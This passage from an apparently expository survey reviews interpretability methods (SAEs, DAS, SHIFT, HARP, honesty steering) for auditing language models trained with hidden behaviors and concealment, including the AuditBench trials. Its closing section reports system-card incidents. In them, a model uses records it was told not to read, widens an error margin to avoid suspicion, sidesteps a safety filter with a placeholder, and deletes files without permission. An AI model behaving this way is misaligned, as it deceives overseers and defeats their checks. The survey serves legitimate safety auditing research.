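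To test how informative this was, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained for. With these results and five chances to question the models, the agent identified the broad purpose of 91% of them. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with 50 chances. Both did worse on specific details, where the agent with the results got a high grade on 30% of the models and the agent without them on 1%.

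The method probably works so well because the fine-tuning was narrow. If every training example is about finance, a model can lower its loss by always favoring finance-related text, even when the input is unrelated. When Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned models' activations along the average difference with the original model's, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

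Mixing other data into the training weakened the trace. When the mix contained as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text, every agent averaged below 2 out of 5, the lowest grade that counted as identifying the broad purpose. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. The method is therefore likely to be much less useful on a commercial model, whose developers train it on many kinds of data at once. The trace also shows what the training was about, but not how the model uses it. For a model with a loyalty to Russia, the trace might reveal "Russia" and "policy" but not whether the model's advice favors Russia.

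### When comparing replies is enough

In the comparison by Kempf and colleagues described earlier, a language model that only read the replies found the harmful financial advice, and so did the SAE method. The language model's description was that the model being studied gives "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice. This was easier to use than one of the SAE method's descriptions, which was about connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions.

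The finding that the model gives harmful advice was accurate every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts, or about 17 of 500. A behavior a tenth as common would have appeared about twice, and either method could easily have missed it. Both methods missed the model's assumption that the user is a woman, partly because few of the prompts were likely to reveal it. The methods instead reported side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter replies.

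Comparing replies works even on models whose activations are private, but neither method could locate the tendency within the model because both used only the replies. The OpenAI team could test its latents by steering because they came from GPT-4o's own activations.

### When there is no earlier version

An outside auditor may have only the finished model. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare such a model with a panel of four others from different developers. They train one shared dictionary on the panel, fit a linear map from the shared latents to the new model's activations, and then train a second SAE on the part of those activations that the map does not explain.

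To test this, they planted three odd goals, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in both a Mistral and a Qwen model. In all six cases, the top-ranked latent in the second SAE matched the planted goal, and intervening on that latent stopped the model from pursuing the goal. On Mistral, they also tried an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder (a dictionary trained on two models at once), but neither succeeded.

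However, the shared dictionary failed to explain 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's, so the second SAE also has to describe much that is unusual but harmless, or that the map fitted badly. In Qwen, the second SAE produced a group of latents for emergency powers, media restrictions and public order, and steering with them changed how often the model refused political questions. Wu and Che present this as a difference from the four reference models, not as proof of a hidden goal.

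Comparing models can miss a variable that they share. If a model already favored Russia before fine-tuning, subtracting the earlier version's activations could remove the evidence of that preference. A panel has the same weakness when all of its models learned a preference from similar text, because the shared dictionary would then represent that preference as common to all of them.

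## Combining discovery with supervised search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can only test a variable that someone has already named. An investigator can use an unsupervised method to suggest candidate variables, which are still untested, and then use a supervised method such as DAS to locate and test them. Researchers have combined the two in several ways, which differ mainly in the stage at which a person supplies labels. That stage determines what the method can still discover.

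### Choosing latents with labels

The simplest way to combine the two is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without labels, then use labels to train a mask that selects the latents carrying a named variable. Because the labels affect only the mask, the same SAE can be reused for many variables. These masks scored below DAS in benchmark tests, so someone who only wants to control a known variable has little reason to use one.

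Unlike a subspace from DAS, a mask has the advantage of selecting latents with descriptions that people can read. If an auditor trains a mask for NATO and it selects latents for Russian gas, Russian banks and the war in Ukraine, the auditor can see that "NATO" is probably the wrong name for the variable.

Labels can also rank latents without any training of a mask. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, trained a probe for a concept and gave each latent the score

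(*d*·*p*) × (average activity with the concept − average activity without it)

where *d* is the latent's direction and *p* is the probe's list of weights. For example, if *d*·*p* is 0.5 and a latent's average activity is 3 on biographies of women and 1 on biographies of men, its score is 1. A latent that is equally active on both scores 0, however well its direction matches the probe.

### Removing an unwanted cue by reading latents

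A person can also supply the judgment that labels would otherwise provide. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a method called SHIFT for classifiers that rely on the wrong cue. It has four steps:

1. Use gradients to find the latents that most affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each latent and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
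3. Set the irrelevant latents to 0.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those latents still switched off.

They tested SHIFT on the professor and nurse biographies mentioned earlier, whose training labels can't separate profession from gender. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The first step returned 67 latents for a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. For Gemma-2-2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. In the table, "matches gender" is the accuracy of the predictions when treated as guesses about gender, so 50% means that the classifier ignores gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

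| Measure | Original classifier | Random latents removed | SHIFT | SHIFT, then retraining | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: profession | 61.9% | 61.8% | 88.5% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Pythia: matches gender | 87.4% | 87.5% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Pythia: worst group | 24.4% | 24.4% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemma: profession | 67.7% | 67.3% | 76.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
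| Gemma: matches gender | 81.9% | 82.3% | 51.5% | 52.4% | 50.6% |
| Gemma: worst group | 18.2% | 18.0% | 50.0% | 92.9% | 93.1% |

After retraining, the classifiers were about as good as ones trained on balanced data. Removing the same number of random latents had no effect, so the choice of latents matters. On Pythia, the researchers also used gender labels from the balanced data, instead of human judgment, to choose which 55 latents to remove. This gave the same overall accuracy but lower accuracy for the worst group, at 62.9%.

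The strongest objection is that the task is too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports the results of deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data. A probe trained on the remaining text reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. However, that probe read an earlier layer than SHIFT's probe did, and at SHIFT's layer, deleting the words gave only 86.5%. An investigator without balanced data might not have known which layer to choose.

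The post also separates SHIFT's latents by where they occur in Pythia. Ten of the 55 come from an SAE on the model's embeddings, which represent individual tokens before any layer processes them. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%, but accuracy for the worst group fell to 58.5%. Much of SHIFT's success on this task could therefore come from doing roughly what a list of gendered words would do.

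Marks replied that this weakens the case for expecting SHIFT to work on harder tasks, but does not undermine the case for trying it. If no data separate the wanted cue from the unwanted one, almost every other method fails. The only exception Marks knew of was the concept bottleneck, which limits a classifier to a set of human-readable concepts. A version of it reached 90.2% on Gemma before any retraining, compared with SHIFT's 76.0%.

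This reply seems right, but it leaves SHIFT without a convincing demonstration. Deleting words requires knowing the cue beforehand, whereas a person who reads the latents might notice gender without having suspected it. Deletion also works only when a short list of words carries the cue. It would not remove a preference for Russia from a question about air defenses for Ukraine, because the question need not mention Russia. SHIFT might work there, or it might fail for the same reason as deletion, and tests on the biographies can't show which. The biographies are still used as a test, for example in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026).

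Karvonen and colleagues replaced the person with a language model and added a second dataset of product reviews. They scored each SAE by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced data − original accuracy)

By this measure, the original SHIFT experiment achieved 86% of the possible improvement on Pythia and 30% on Gemma before retraining. In their Gemma tests, SAEs reached 85% of their final score after a tenth of their training. One would expect this if the test mostly depends on latents for very common words. The automated version also used a language model to rate each latent against listed concepts such as gender and profession. Someone therefore had to name the cue in advance, which removed part of SHIFT's appeal.

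### Reserving slots for named concepts

Labels can also be used while training the dictionary. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) first trains an ordinary SAE, then continues training it with a few latents, called slots, reserved for named concepts. The other latents are free to represent anything that helps reconstruct the activations. The main experiment used six slots and 10,000 free latents.

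The second stage minimizes the sum of four terms, each with its own weight:

*L* = *L*(SAE) + λ₁*L*(slot) + λ₂*L*(overlap) + λ₃*L*(answer)

The first term is the ordinary SAE loss. The slot term is low when the slot for the labeled concept is the most active. The overlap term is the sum of the squared correlations between the slots and the free latents, so it discourages the free latents from carrying the same information as the slots. The answer term is low when a small added network predicts the right answer from the slots alone.

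Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each test question was about one of six facts, such as a person's birth date or university. In the sixth layer, the correct slot was the most active one for every question with familiar wording and 91% of those with new wording. In an ordinary SAE, the same concepts were spread over hundreds or thousands of latents.

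To test control, they multiplied another slot's direction by a chosen strength and added it to the activation. For example, adding the university direction should make a question about someone's birth date produce the name of that person's university. This is steering, not an interchange intervention, because it copies nothing from a second input. It worked 84.7% of the time at a strength of 2, 54% at a strength of 1, and 23% at a strength of 10. (The 84.7% is from the paper's table of results; the abstract gives 94.8%.) In about three-quarters of the failures at a strength of 2, the model still gave the right type of answer, such as the wrong university.

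Removing each of the added terms shows what it contributes. The control scores use the best strength for each version.

| Training | Correct slot, new wording | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 91% | 85% |
| Without the slot term | 17% | 5% |
| Without the overlap term | 69% | 5% |
| Without the answer term | 17% | 72% |

A random guess would pick the correct slot 17% of the time. Without the overlap term, the slots can still indicate which fact the question asks for, but they barely control the answer, perhaps because the free latents carry the same information. Without the answer term, the slots control the answer fairly well but no longer indicate which fact the question asks for.

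A second task required two steps, such as finding the classmate of someone's mentor. The experiment used 20 slots and 100,000 free latents. The correct slot was the most active one at both steps on every question, and steering with the slots succeeded about four times as often as steering with an ordinary SAE.

In principle, an auditor could reserve slots for every concept that seems relevant and then inspect the free latents for anything unexpected. The overlap term might help by keeping known concepts out of the free latents. But the main experiments measured the slots, and the unlabeled first stage contributed little to their accuracy. The correct slot was the most active one on 97.0% of held-out questions without that stage and 95.4% with it. The first stage mainly improved reconstruction and sparsity.

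Yang and colleagues also caution that the match between slots and concepts comes from their training and may not reflect how GPT-2 organizes the information. Their method therefore has most of the strengths and weaknesses of supervised search, although it still allows for discovery.

Other dictionaries make the labeled part smaller or larger. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) fixed the direction for "red" in a tiny network that encodes colors, using about 83 labeled examples out of 96,064. The network arranged the other colors without labels. Removing the red direction disrupted red but left lime and purple unchanged. This method needs very few labels, but it is applied during training, so an auditor with a finished model could not use it in this form. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional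 representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) assigned every part of the dictionary to a listed concept, such as blond hair or sitting. Such a dictionary can recombine known concepts in new ways but has no entry for an unknown one.

### Letting an agent search for concepts

The combinations so far depend on a dictionary whose free part is fixed once training ends. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, instead keep the activations themselves. Their system, HARP, stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the text around its token. A language model acting as an agent then investigates a new activation without seeing the text that produced it:

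1. Retrieve the stored activations most similar to the new one.
2. Read their texts and guess a concept they share, such as music.
3. Build a direction for the concept, usually by averaging the activations that fit it and subtracting the average of some that don't.
4. Remove that direction from the new activation.
5. Retrieve similar activations again. If music no longer dominates the texts, accept the concept and look for another.

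For an activation *a* and a direction *u* of length 1, the removal is

*a*′ = *a* − (*a*·*u*)*u*

With the activation (1, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, the projection is 2.2, so removing the direction leaves (1, 2) − (1.32, 1.76) = (−0.32, 0.24). This vector has no component along the first direction, and the next search can find texts that resemble it. If removing one direction is not enough to remove a concept, the agent can remove a subspace of several directions.

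The agent in this search chooses the concepts without labeled data and can make them broader or narrower. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP on summaries of bills in the US Congress and short Wikipedia passages. They averaged the activations over each passage and asked for five concepts, and a language model judged how many of the passage's main ideas those concepts covered. HARP's coverage was 1.9 times that of an SAE and 1.6 times that of an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations.

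At first, HARP did badly on the bills. The stored documents included few legal texts, so even the most similar activations had nothing to do with a bill's subject. After the researchers added a small set of legal documents, none of them from the test, HARP did well. This is an advantage over an SAE or oracle, which would have needed more training. But the researchers knew what the passages were about, so they could see which kind of text was missing. An auditor looking for an unknown variable may not know which documents to add.

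The table shows three other tests. A detection score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. In the gender and secret-word tests, the models had learned to assume the user's gender, or to hint at a secret word, without saying so.

| Test | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Detecting it among closely related texts | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
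| Identifying the assumed gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |
| Identifying the secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |

HARP did better than the SAE on every test but worse than the oracle on secret words, although the paper's abstract says it outperformed both methods at eliciting secrets. HARP also steered the model better than SAE latents did, but both scored poorly, with 0.20 for HARP and 0.02 for the latents on a scale from 0 to 2.

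These tests provide little evidence about the open-ended search. For detection and gender, the agent knew which concept to look for and wrote contrasting sentences to build a direction, which is supervised learning with examples written by a language model. For secret words, it retrieved texts once and guessed from them. Only the test on bills and Wikipedia passages used the full cycle of guessing and removing.

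The cycle also doesn't test whether the direction affects the model's behavior. When music disappears from the retrieved texts, this shows that the direction captured what the texts had in common, but not that the model uses it. Balasubramanian and Feizi mention that HARP could add causal interventions. Without them, the concepts it finds are candidates that a method like DAS could test.

### Using failures to improve a hypothesis

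An investigator may already have a hypothesis that partly works. In the earlier NATO example, DAS scored 90%, and the failures were on questions about Russian gas. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looks for this kind of pattern by sorting inputs by whether a hypothesis works on them.

One approach starts with inputs that the model answers correctly and uses DAS or a similar method to find a candidate location. It then swaps that part of the activation between many pairs of inputs and connects two inputs if the swap gives the expected result in both directions. Next, it searches for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finally, it trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

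SAE latents are used only in the last step, as one possible input to the classifier. The groups come from the swaps, which depend on a hypothesis that a person supplied. The latents therefore help describe or predict where the hypothesis fails, but they are not used to find the failures.

Li and colleagues repaired an incomplete account of a small version of GPT-2 that they had trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true or false. Their first account contained only the final answer. DAS found an early location that scored 78% for the answer, and the inputs there split into two groups. In one group, "A and B" was always false, so the answer was the same as C, and a subspace that carried only C could be mistaken for one that carried the whole answer. They added "A and B" to the account and repeated the procedure, which revealed A as a separate variable.

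The resulting account of the network was complete and distinguished "(A and B) or C" from "(A or C) and (B or C)", even though the two formulas always give the same answer. A classifier that read SAE latents mostly agreed with one that read the true values of A, B and C. This work shows that failures can suggest a missing variable, but the researchers already knew which variables to look for.

Their tests on larger models diagnosed failures but did not repair them. In one, Gemma-2-2B read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and had to say who filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the person by the position of the sentence. This hypothesis worked for sentences near the beginning or end but failed for those in the middle. They used a classifier to select the inputs on which the hypothesis works. When the classifier used only the sentence's position,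 81% of pairs in the selected group were connected, compared with 97% when it used SAE latents. The latents therefore contained useful information that the researchers' own label lacked.

The other test concerned the language spoken in a city. A subspace for language in Llama-3.1-8B scored only 14.3%, although nearly all swaps worked within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. A swap that did nothing would also pass within these groups, since replacing English with English should leave the answer unchanged. SAE latents predicted the groups with 90% accuracy, but their descriptions gave only weak hints about what the cities in each group had in common, which was obvious from the cities' names.

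An auditor whose NATO hypothesis has failed should therefore read the failed questions before looking at latents. If there are hundreds of failed questions, a latent for Russia that predicts the failures could still be a useful clue.

### A full procedure with illustrative numbers

The following example, with illustrative numbers, combines the most useful parts of these methods. Suppose an auditor notices that a model supports most policy proposals but answers "no" to some that similar models support. The auditor doesn't know what those proposals have in common.

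The auditor collects 60 of these unexpected refusals and uses an SAE with 65,536 latents. For each latent, the auditor uses a gradient to estimate how much removing it would change the model's preference for "no" over "yes", then keeps the 50 latents with the largest average effects.

A language model then describes each latent from texts that activate it weakly as well as strongly. Of the 50 latents, 28 concern grammar or the format of the question and 12 concern policy in general. The other 10 have more specific subjects, including gas pipelines, sanctions, NATO and Russia. From these 10, the auditor hypothesizes that the model has a yes-or-no variable for whether a proposal would harm Russia, and that the model answers "no" when the value is yes.

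The closest alternative hypothesis is that the variable records only whether the question mentions Russia. Most proposals that harm Russia also mention it, so the auditor has to write pairs that distinguish harming Russia from mentioning it. In the table, the base is always a proposal to fund a new library, which the model supports.

| Source proposal | Expected answer if the variable is harm to Russia | Expected answer if the variable is mention of Russia |
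|---|---|---|
| Replace Russian gas with solar power | No | No |
| Repair a local bridge | Yes | Yes |
| Borrow paintings from a Russian museum | Yes | No |
| Give Ukraine air defenses | No | Yes |

The auditor can begin by asking the model these questions directly. If its answers favor borrowing the paintings and oppose the air defenses, mention of Russia can't explain them. The auditor still needs the swaps to find where the model stores the variable, because a search could easily find nearby information about Russia instead.

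The auditor writes 200 pairs with varied bases. 80 of them separate the two hypotheses, as the last two rows of the table do. Half of the pairs of each kind should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap that does nothing scores 50%. The auditor uses 100 pairs to train DAS, 20 to choose the layer and token position, and 80 for the final test. Each set has the same share of separating pairs, and no topic appears in more than one set.

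The final test compares the DAS subspace with a random subspace of the same size and with the Russia latent that suggested the hypothesis:

| What the swap replaces | 48 ordinary pairs | 32 separating pairs | All 80 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 24 correct (50%) | 16 correct (50%) | 50% |
| Original latent | 34 correct (71%) | 9 correct (28%) | 54% |
| DAS subspace | 45 correct (94%) | 27 correct (84%) | 90% |

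The original latent outperforms the random subspace on ordinary pairs but does worse on separating pairs. It sometimes changes the answer when the source mentions a Russian museum, but never when the source concerns air defenses for Ukraine. The latent evidently encodes the mention of Russia. That was enough to suggest the hypothesis, but an auditor who stopped there would have located the wrong variable.

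The DAS subspace averages 90%, the same as the mistaken NATO subspace in the earlier example. But on pairs that separate the hypotheses, the DAS subspace scores 84%, while the NATO subspace scored 0%. The rival hypothesis always predicts the opposite answer on these pairs, so it is right only 16% of the time. With only 32 such pairs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the result clearly favors harm over mention but gives only a rough estimate of the subspace's accuracy.

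The random subspace is a fairly weak check because it hasn't been optimized. The auditor should also train DAS on the same pairs with their expected answers shuffled. If the resulting subspace scores much above 50% on the real test pairs, DAS is probably relying on something other than the proposed variable.

If the DAS subspace had scored well on ordinary pairs but badly on separating ones, it would probably have encoded the mention of Russia. The auditor could then have added more separating pairs to the training set or tried a later layer. If it had scored about 50% on both, the auditor could have returned to the list of 50 latents. Someone who tests many hypotheses this way needs new test pairs for the final one, because a hypothesis may do well on the old pairs by luck.

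### When the variable never reaches the test

The supervised test can reject a wrong hypothesis but can't generate a new one. If the dictionary has no latent that suggests Russia, or the latent ranks 51st, or its description mentions only gas prices, the auditor won't write the right pairs and DAS won't search for the right variable.

Some illustrative probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the dictionary contains a useful latent, a 50% chance that such a latent reaches the top 50, and a 50% chance that its description leads the auditor to the right hypothesis. If DAS then confirms a correct hypothesis 90% of the time, the whole procedure succeeds with probability

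0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09

A perfect version of DAS would raise this only to 10%, while doubling the chance that the dictionary contains a useful latent would raise it to 18%. As long as the lists are this poor, better lists therefore help an auditor much more than better supervised methods do.

Dictionaries leave out things that matter. Marks and colleagues removed the part of the residual stream that their SAEs failed to reconstruct, and the models became much worse at choosing the correct verb form, even though grammar is common in any text. SHIFT can't help with a cue stored in that part, since there are no latents there for a person to read. HARP's 26 million stored activations would most likely also lack a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens.

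*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained SAEs aimed at rare concepts and used them with SHIFT on the biographies. The additional latents accounted for part of what a general SAE had left unexplained, but someone still has to guess the right area for the specialized SAEs to cover.

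## Trials on models with hidden behaviors

In a discovery trial, one team trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and an investigator who hasn't been told the behavior tries to identify it. Earlier trials used only a handful of models, but AuditBench, from Sheshadri and colleagues, has 56. Its investigators did best with tools that only prompt the model. Tools that read or change activations helped on some models and hurt on others, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) added little overall.

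### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviors in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Besides the secret loyalty to Russia, the behaviors include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, criticizing specific laws on AI, and writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Two copies learned the behavior from example conversations, and the other two from invented documents that describe it. All four then had further training not to disclose the behavior, with a stricter method for one copy of each kind.

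The investigator is also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is studying, and in most settings it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and another model judges whether any of them describes the planted behavior. The investigator ran 16 times on each model in each of 13 settings, so each setting's overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

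This trial is close to the test of discovery proposed earlier, but the investigator only has to name the behavior, not find where the model stores it. Also, every model in the trial has a planted behavior, so the trial can't measure how often a tool would raise a false alarm about an ordinary model.

### What the investigators found

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
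| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Many invented user messages | 53.2% |
| Many replies with a chosen opening | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results of an automated set of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Replies steered toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all make the model write something other than an ordinary reply. One, for example, has it write the next message from a user. The model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared the model's replies to people from different companies, and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one copy and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that use activations helped with this behavior.

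These tools succeeded because a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques were no better than chat.

The five tools that use activations were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into predicted words. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against disclosure, but made almost no difference on the matching models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stricter training, the average success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

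The SAE tool had some handicaps. Its dictionary was trained on the original Llama model, which didn't have the planted behaviors. The tool also showed only the latents active on 50 fixed, general questions, and the investigator couldn't run it on others. If a loyalty to Russia affects only policy discussions, the 50 questions might never have activated the relevant latents.

SAEs helped most clearly with the bias against AI regulation. On one of the four models with this bias, the investigator identified it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE latents. The latents concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the investigator to keep asking about AI policy until the bias appeared. The investigator identified the bias in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with each of two of the prompting tools.

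An increase from 1 to 8 on a single model is unlikely to be luck, but Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example out of many. They had also used this model, along with 11 others, to tune the filter that selects which latents the investigator sees. The example is therefore favorable to SAEs, yet an auditor would still have done better with prompts.

### Why useful evidence often failed to produce the right guess

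For the model that puts test answers into its code, the SAE tool returned a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The latent was relevant because such problems come with tests, but it identified only the setting in which the behavior occurs. The investigator still had to guess what the model does there, and asked general questions about puzzles and coding without checking whether the model's solutions merely contained the expected answers.

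Investigators also misinterpreted evidence that was in plain English. Another model becomes drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. Summaries of test conversations described this change directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Some tools failed because investigators barely used them. Investigators never tried the one-prompt version of text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted investigators. In runs where they read the summaries of test conversations, they questioned the model about a third as often as investigators with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries raised success from 17 to 41 of 64 runs for models that defer to users who are wrong, but lowered it from 60 to 37 for models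 that withhold information to protect animals.

A tool's value therefore depends on who is using it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap between finding evidence and using it may narrow as investigators become more capable. They also report that three of four human teams found a hidden objective in an earlier experiment at Anthropic. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite that experiment as a success for interpretability. However, they report that the teams with interpretability tools did better than a team that had no access to the data, so data access may explain part of the difference.

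### Using an honesty direction to reveal something else

An auditor who doesn't know the hidden behavior can still use supervision to find a direction for a general trait such as honesty. If steering the model along that direction made it describe its own behavior, its description could lead the auditor to a variable that nobody had specified.

In AuditBench, steering models toward honesty lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues computed the steering direction from a single pair of conversations that differed only in the last reply, which was honest in one and dishonest in the other. They took the difference between the activations at the final token in layer 40, then added 0.75 times that difference at every token while the model answered questions. The investigator saw the steered and ordinary replies side by side. Its success rate fell partly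 because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) had much more success with a different direction. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asks about it. The original Llama model wrote an honest and a dishonest answer to each. They then trained a classifier on the average activations to get a direction *v* of length 1 and a boundary *m* between the two kinds of answer.

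Their first method changes an activation *h* only if its projection *h*·*v* is below *m*. The edited activation is

*h* + (*s* − *h*·*v*)*v*

where *s* is a fixed target on the honest side. This is the formula for an interchange along one direction, with a chosen target in place of the source's projection. For example, let *h* be (1, 2) and *v* be (0.6, 0.8), so that the projection is 2.2. If *m* is 3 and *s* is 5, the edit adds 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (2.68, 4.24), which has a projection of 5. An activation with a projection of 4 would stay as it was.

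The second method adds 2*α*(*m* − *h*·*v*)*v* to the same activations, where *α* sets the strength. With *α* = 1 this reflects the activation across the boundary, so the projection of 2.2 becomes 3.8. Activations move in proportion to their distance from the boundary, so those just below it hardly move.

With these methods as its tool, the investigator identified 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviors. Herbster and colleagues give 35% to 39% for AuditBench's honesty steering on the same groups of models, and 42% to 44% without steering. The two tests differ in several ways:

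| | AuditBench's steering | The 2026 steering paper |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of honesty | One pair | 50 scenarios about admitting a mistake |
| Source of the direction | Each model under audit | The original Llama model |
| Layer | 40 | 26 |
| Activations changed | All tokens, by the same amount | Only tokens on the dishonest side |
| Models audited | All four groups | The two groups trained on documents |
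| Success rate | 22.3% | 83% to 91% |

The last two rows make the improvement look larger than it is, because the groups trained on documents were easier to audit. AuditBench's best prompting tool, which asks the model to continue many pieces of plain text, had already reached 86.6% and 82.6% on these groups. The new steering is far better than the old, but about as good as that tool.

The two groups trained on conversations would be a more informative test. The best prompting tool averaged 58.0% over all four groups, which are equal in size, so it must have averaged only about 31% on these two. Honesty steering may also work poorly on them, because it can reveal a behavior only if the model is able to report it. The other models were trained on documents that described their behavior, and they often reported it when asked until they were trained not to disclose it. Most of the models trained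 on conversations didn't report theirs reliably even before that training.

The baselines also differ slightly. Herbster and colleagues give honesty steering a success rate of at least 35% on one of the document groups. Sheshadri and colleagues report that it was 11 points worse than chat there, which implies a rate of about 29%. They retrained half of their models after finding an error in the training data and reran all their experiments, so the two papers may have used different versions of the models. The discrepancy is much too small to explain the improvement.

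Herbster and colleagues credit both the new examples and the new methods. The examples seem especially well suited to an audit, since they concern a model's account of its own conduct. But the trial changed the examples, layer and method together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also included no models without a hidden behavior, so it can't show how often the new steering produces false confessions. On Llama, the first method also puts many harmless tokens on the dishonest side of its boundary, and it lowered accuracy on a broad test of knowledge from 82.2% to 65.8%. The second method lowered it only to 78.9%.

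### What Anthropic reports from its own models

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search for worrying behavior in a model whose developers had not planted any. The search combined concepts listed in advance with unplanned observations.

Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. It used contrasting pairs of texts to pick latents for a list of concepts, such as deception, unsafe behavior and distress, then added others that had stood out in individual transcripts. It regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which one of these latents was unusually active. A language model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those in which Claude was only reading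 about deception. People then read the most worrying groups.

Here the variables had names, but the incidents were unknown. In one incident, a fault in the training setup left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while the model planned this. Emptying the files was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

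The latents were sometimes more informative than the text. When a safety filter stopped an early version of the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script, the model left a place for the user to add it later. Latents for evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote this plan, although the text didn't mention either. In another case, the model came across the answer to its task in records it had been told not to read. It submitted the answer but widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. Latents for manipulation were active, but the written reasoning also showed the deception, since the model wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

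Anthropic also tested whether some of these representations affect behavior. Steering an early version of the model toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering it toward frustration had the opposite effect. Anthropic found these results somewhat unexpected. The researchers had named the emotions beforehand, but they could not have inferred the direction of the effect from the names.

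The effect of steering a latent for unsafe and risky code was even harder to predict. In a transcript where the model searched for login credentials, steering in either direction reduced the searching. Steering against the latent led the model to use ordinary methods instead, while steering toward it made the model more likely to recognize the task as unsafe and refuse. Testing only one direction could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about what the latent does.

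For the system card, Anthropic also searched the model's activations for signs that it treated a situation as a test. An activation verbalizer, Anthropic's version of an activation oracle, described the activations just before each reply. In simulated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it suspected a test, and in most of these the model never mentioned one. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. In real coding sessions, only 7 of about 2,700 turns showed such signs. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, and a probe for the same concept agreed with it only weakly, so these rates are uncertain.

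Such signs matter because a model could behave differently when it treats a situation as a test. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had it. They argue that behavioral tests therefore can't rule out a hidden objective, and that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to do so either.

Anthropic's examples support the more modest claim that internal signals can direct people to transcripts worth reading. They don't show how often the method misses something, because the published cases are successes. When some unwanted actions became more common during training, Anthropic had trouble tracing the change to particular representations. In some cases, the simpler method of searching the training data for key phrases turned up examples that had rewarded similar actions.

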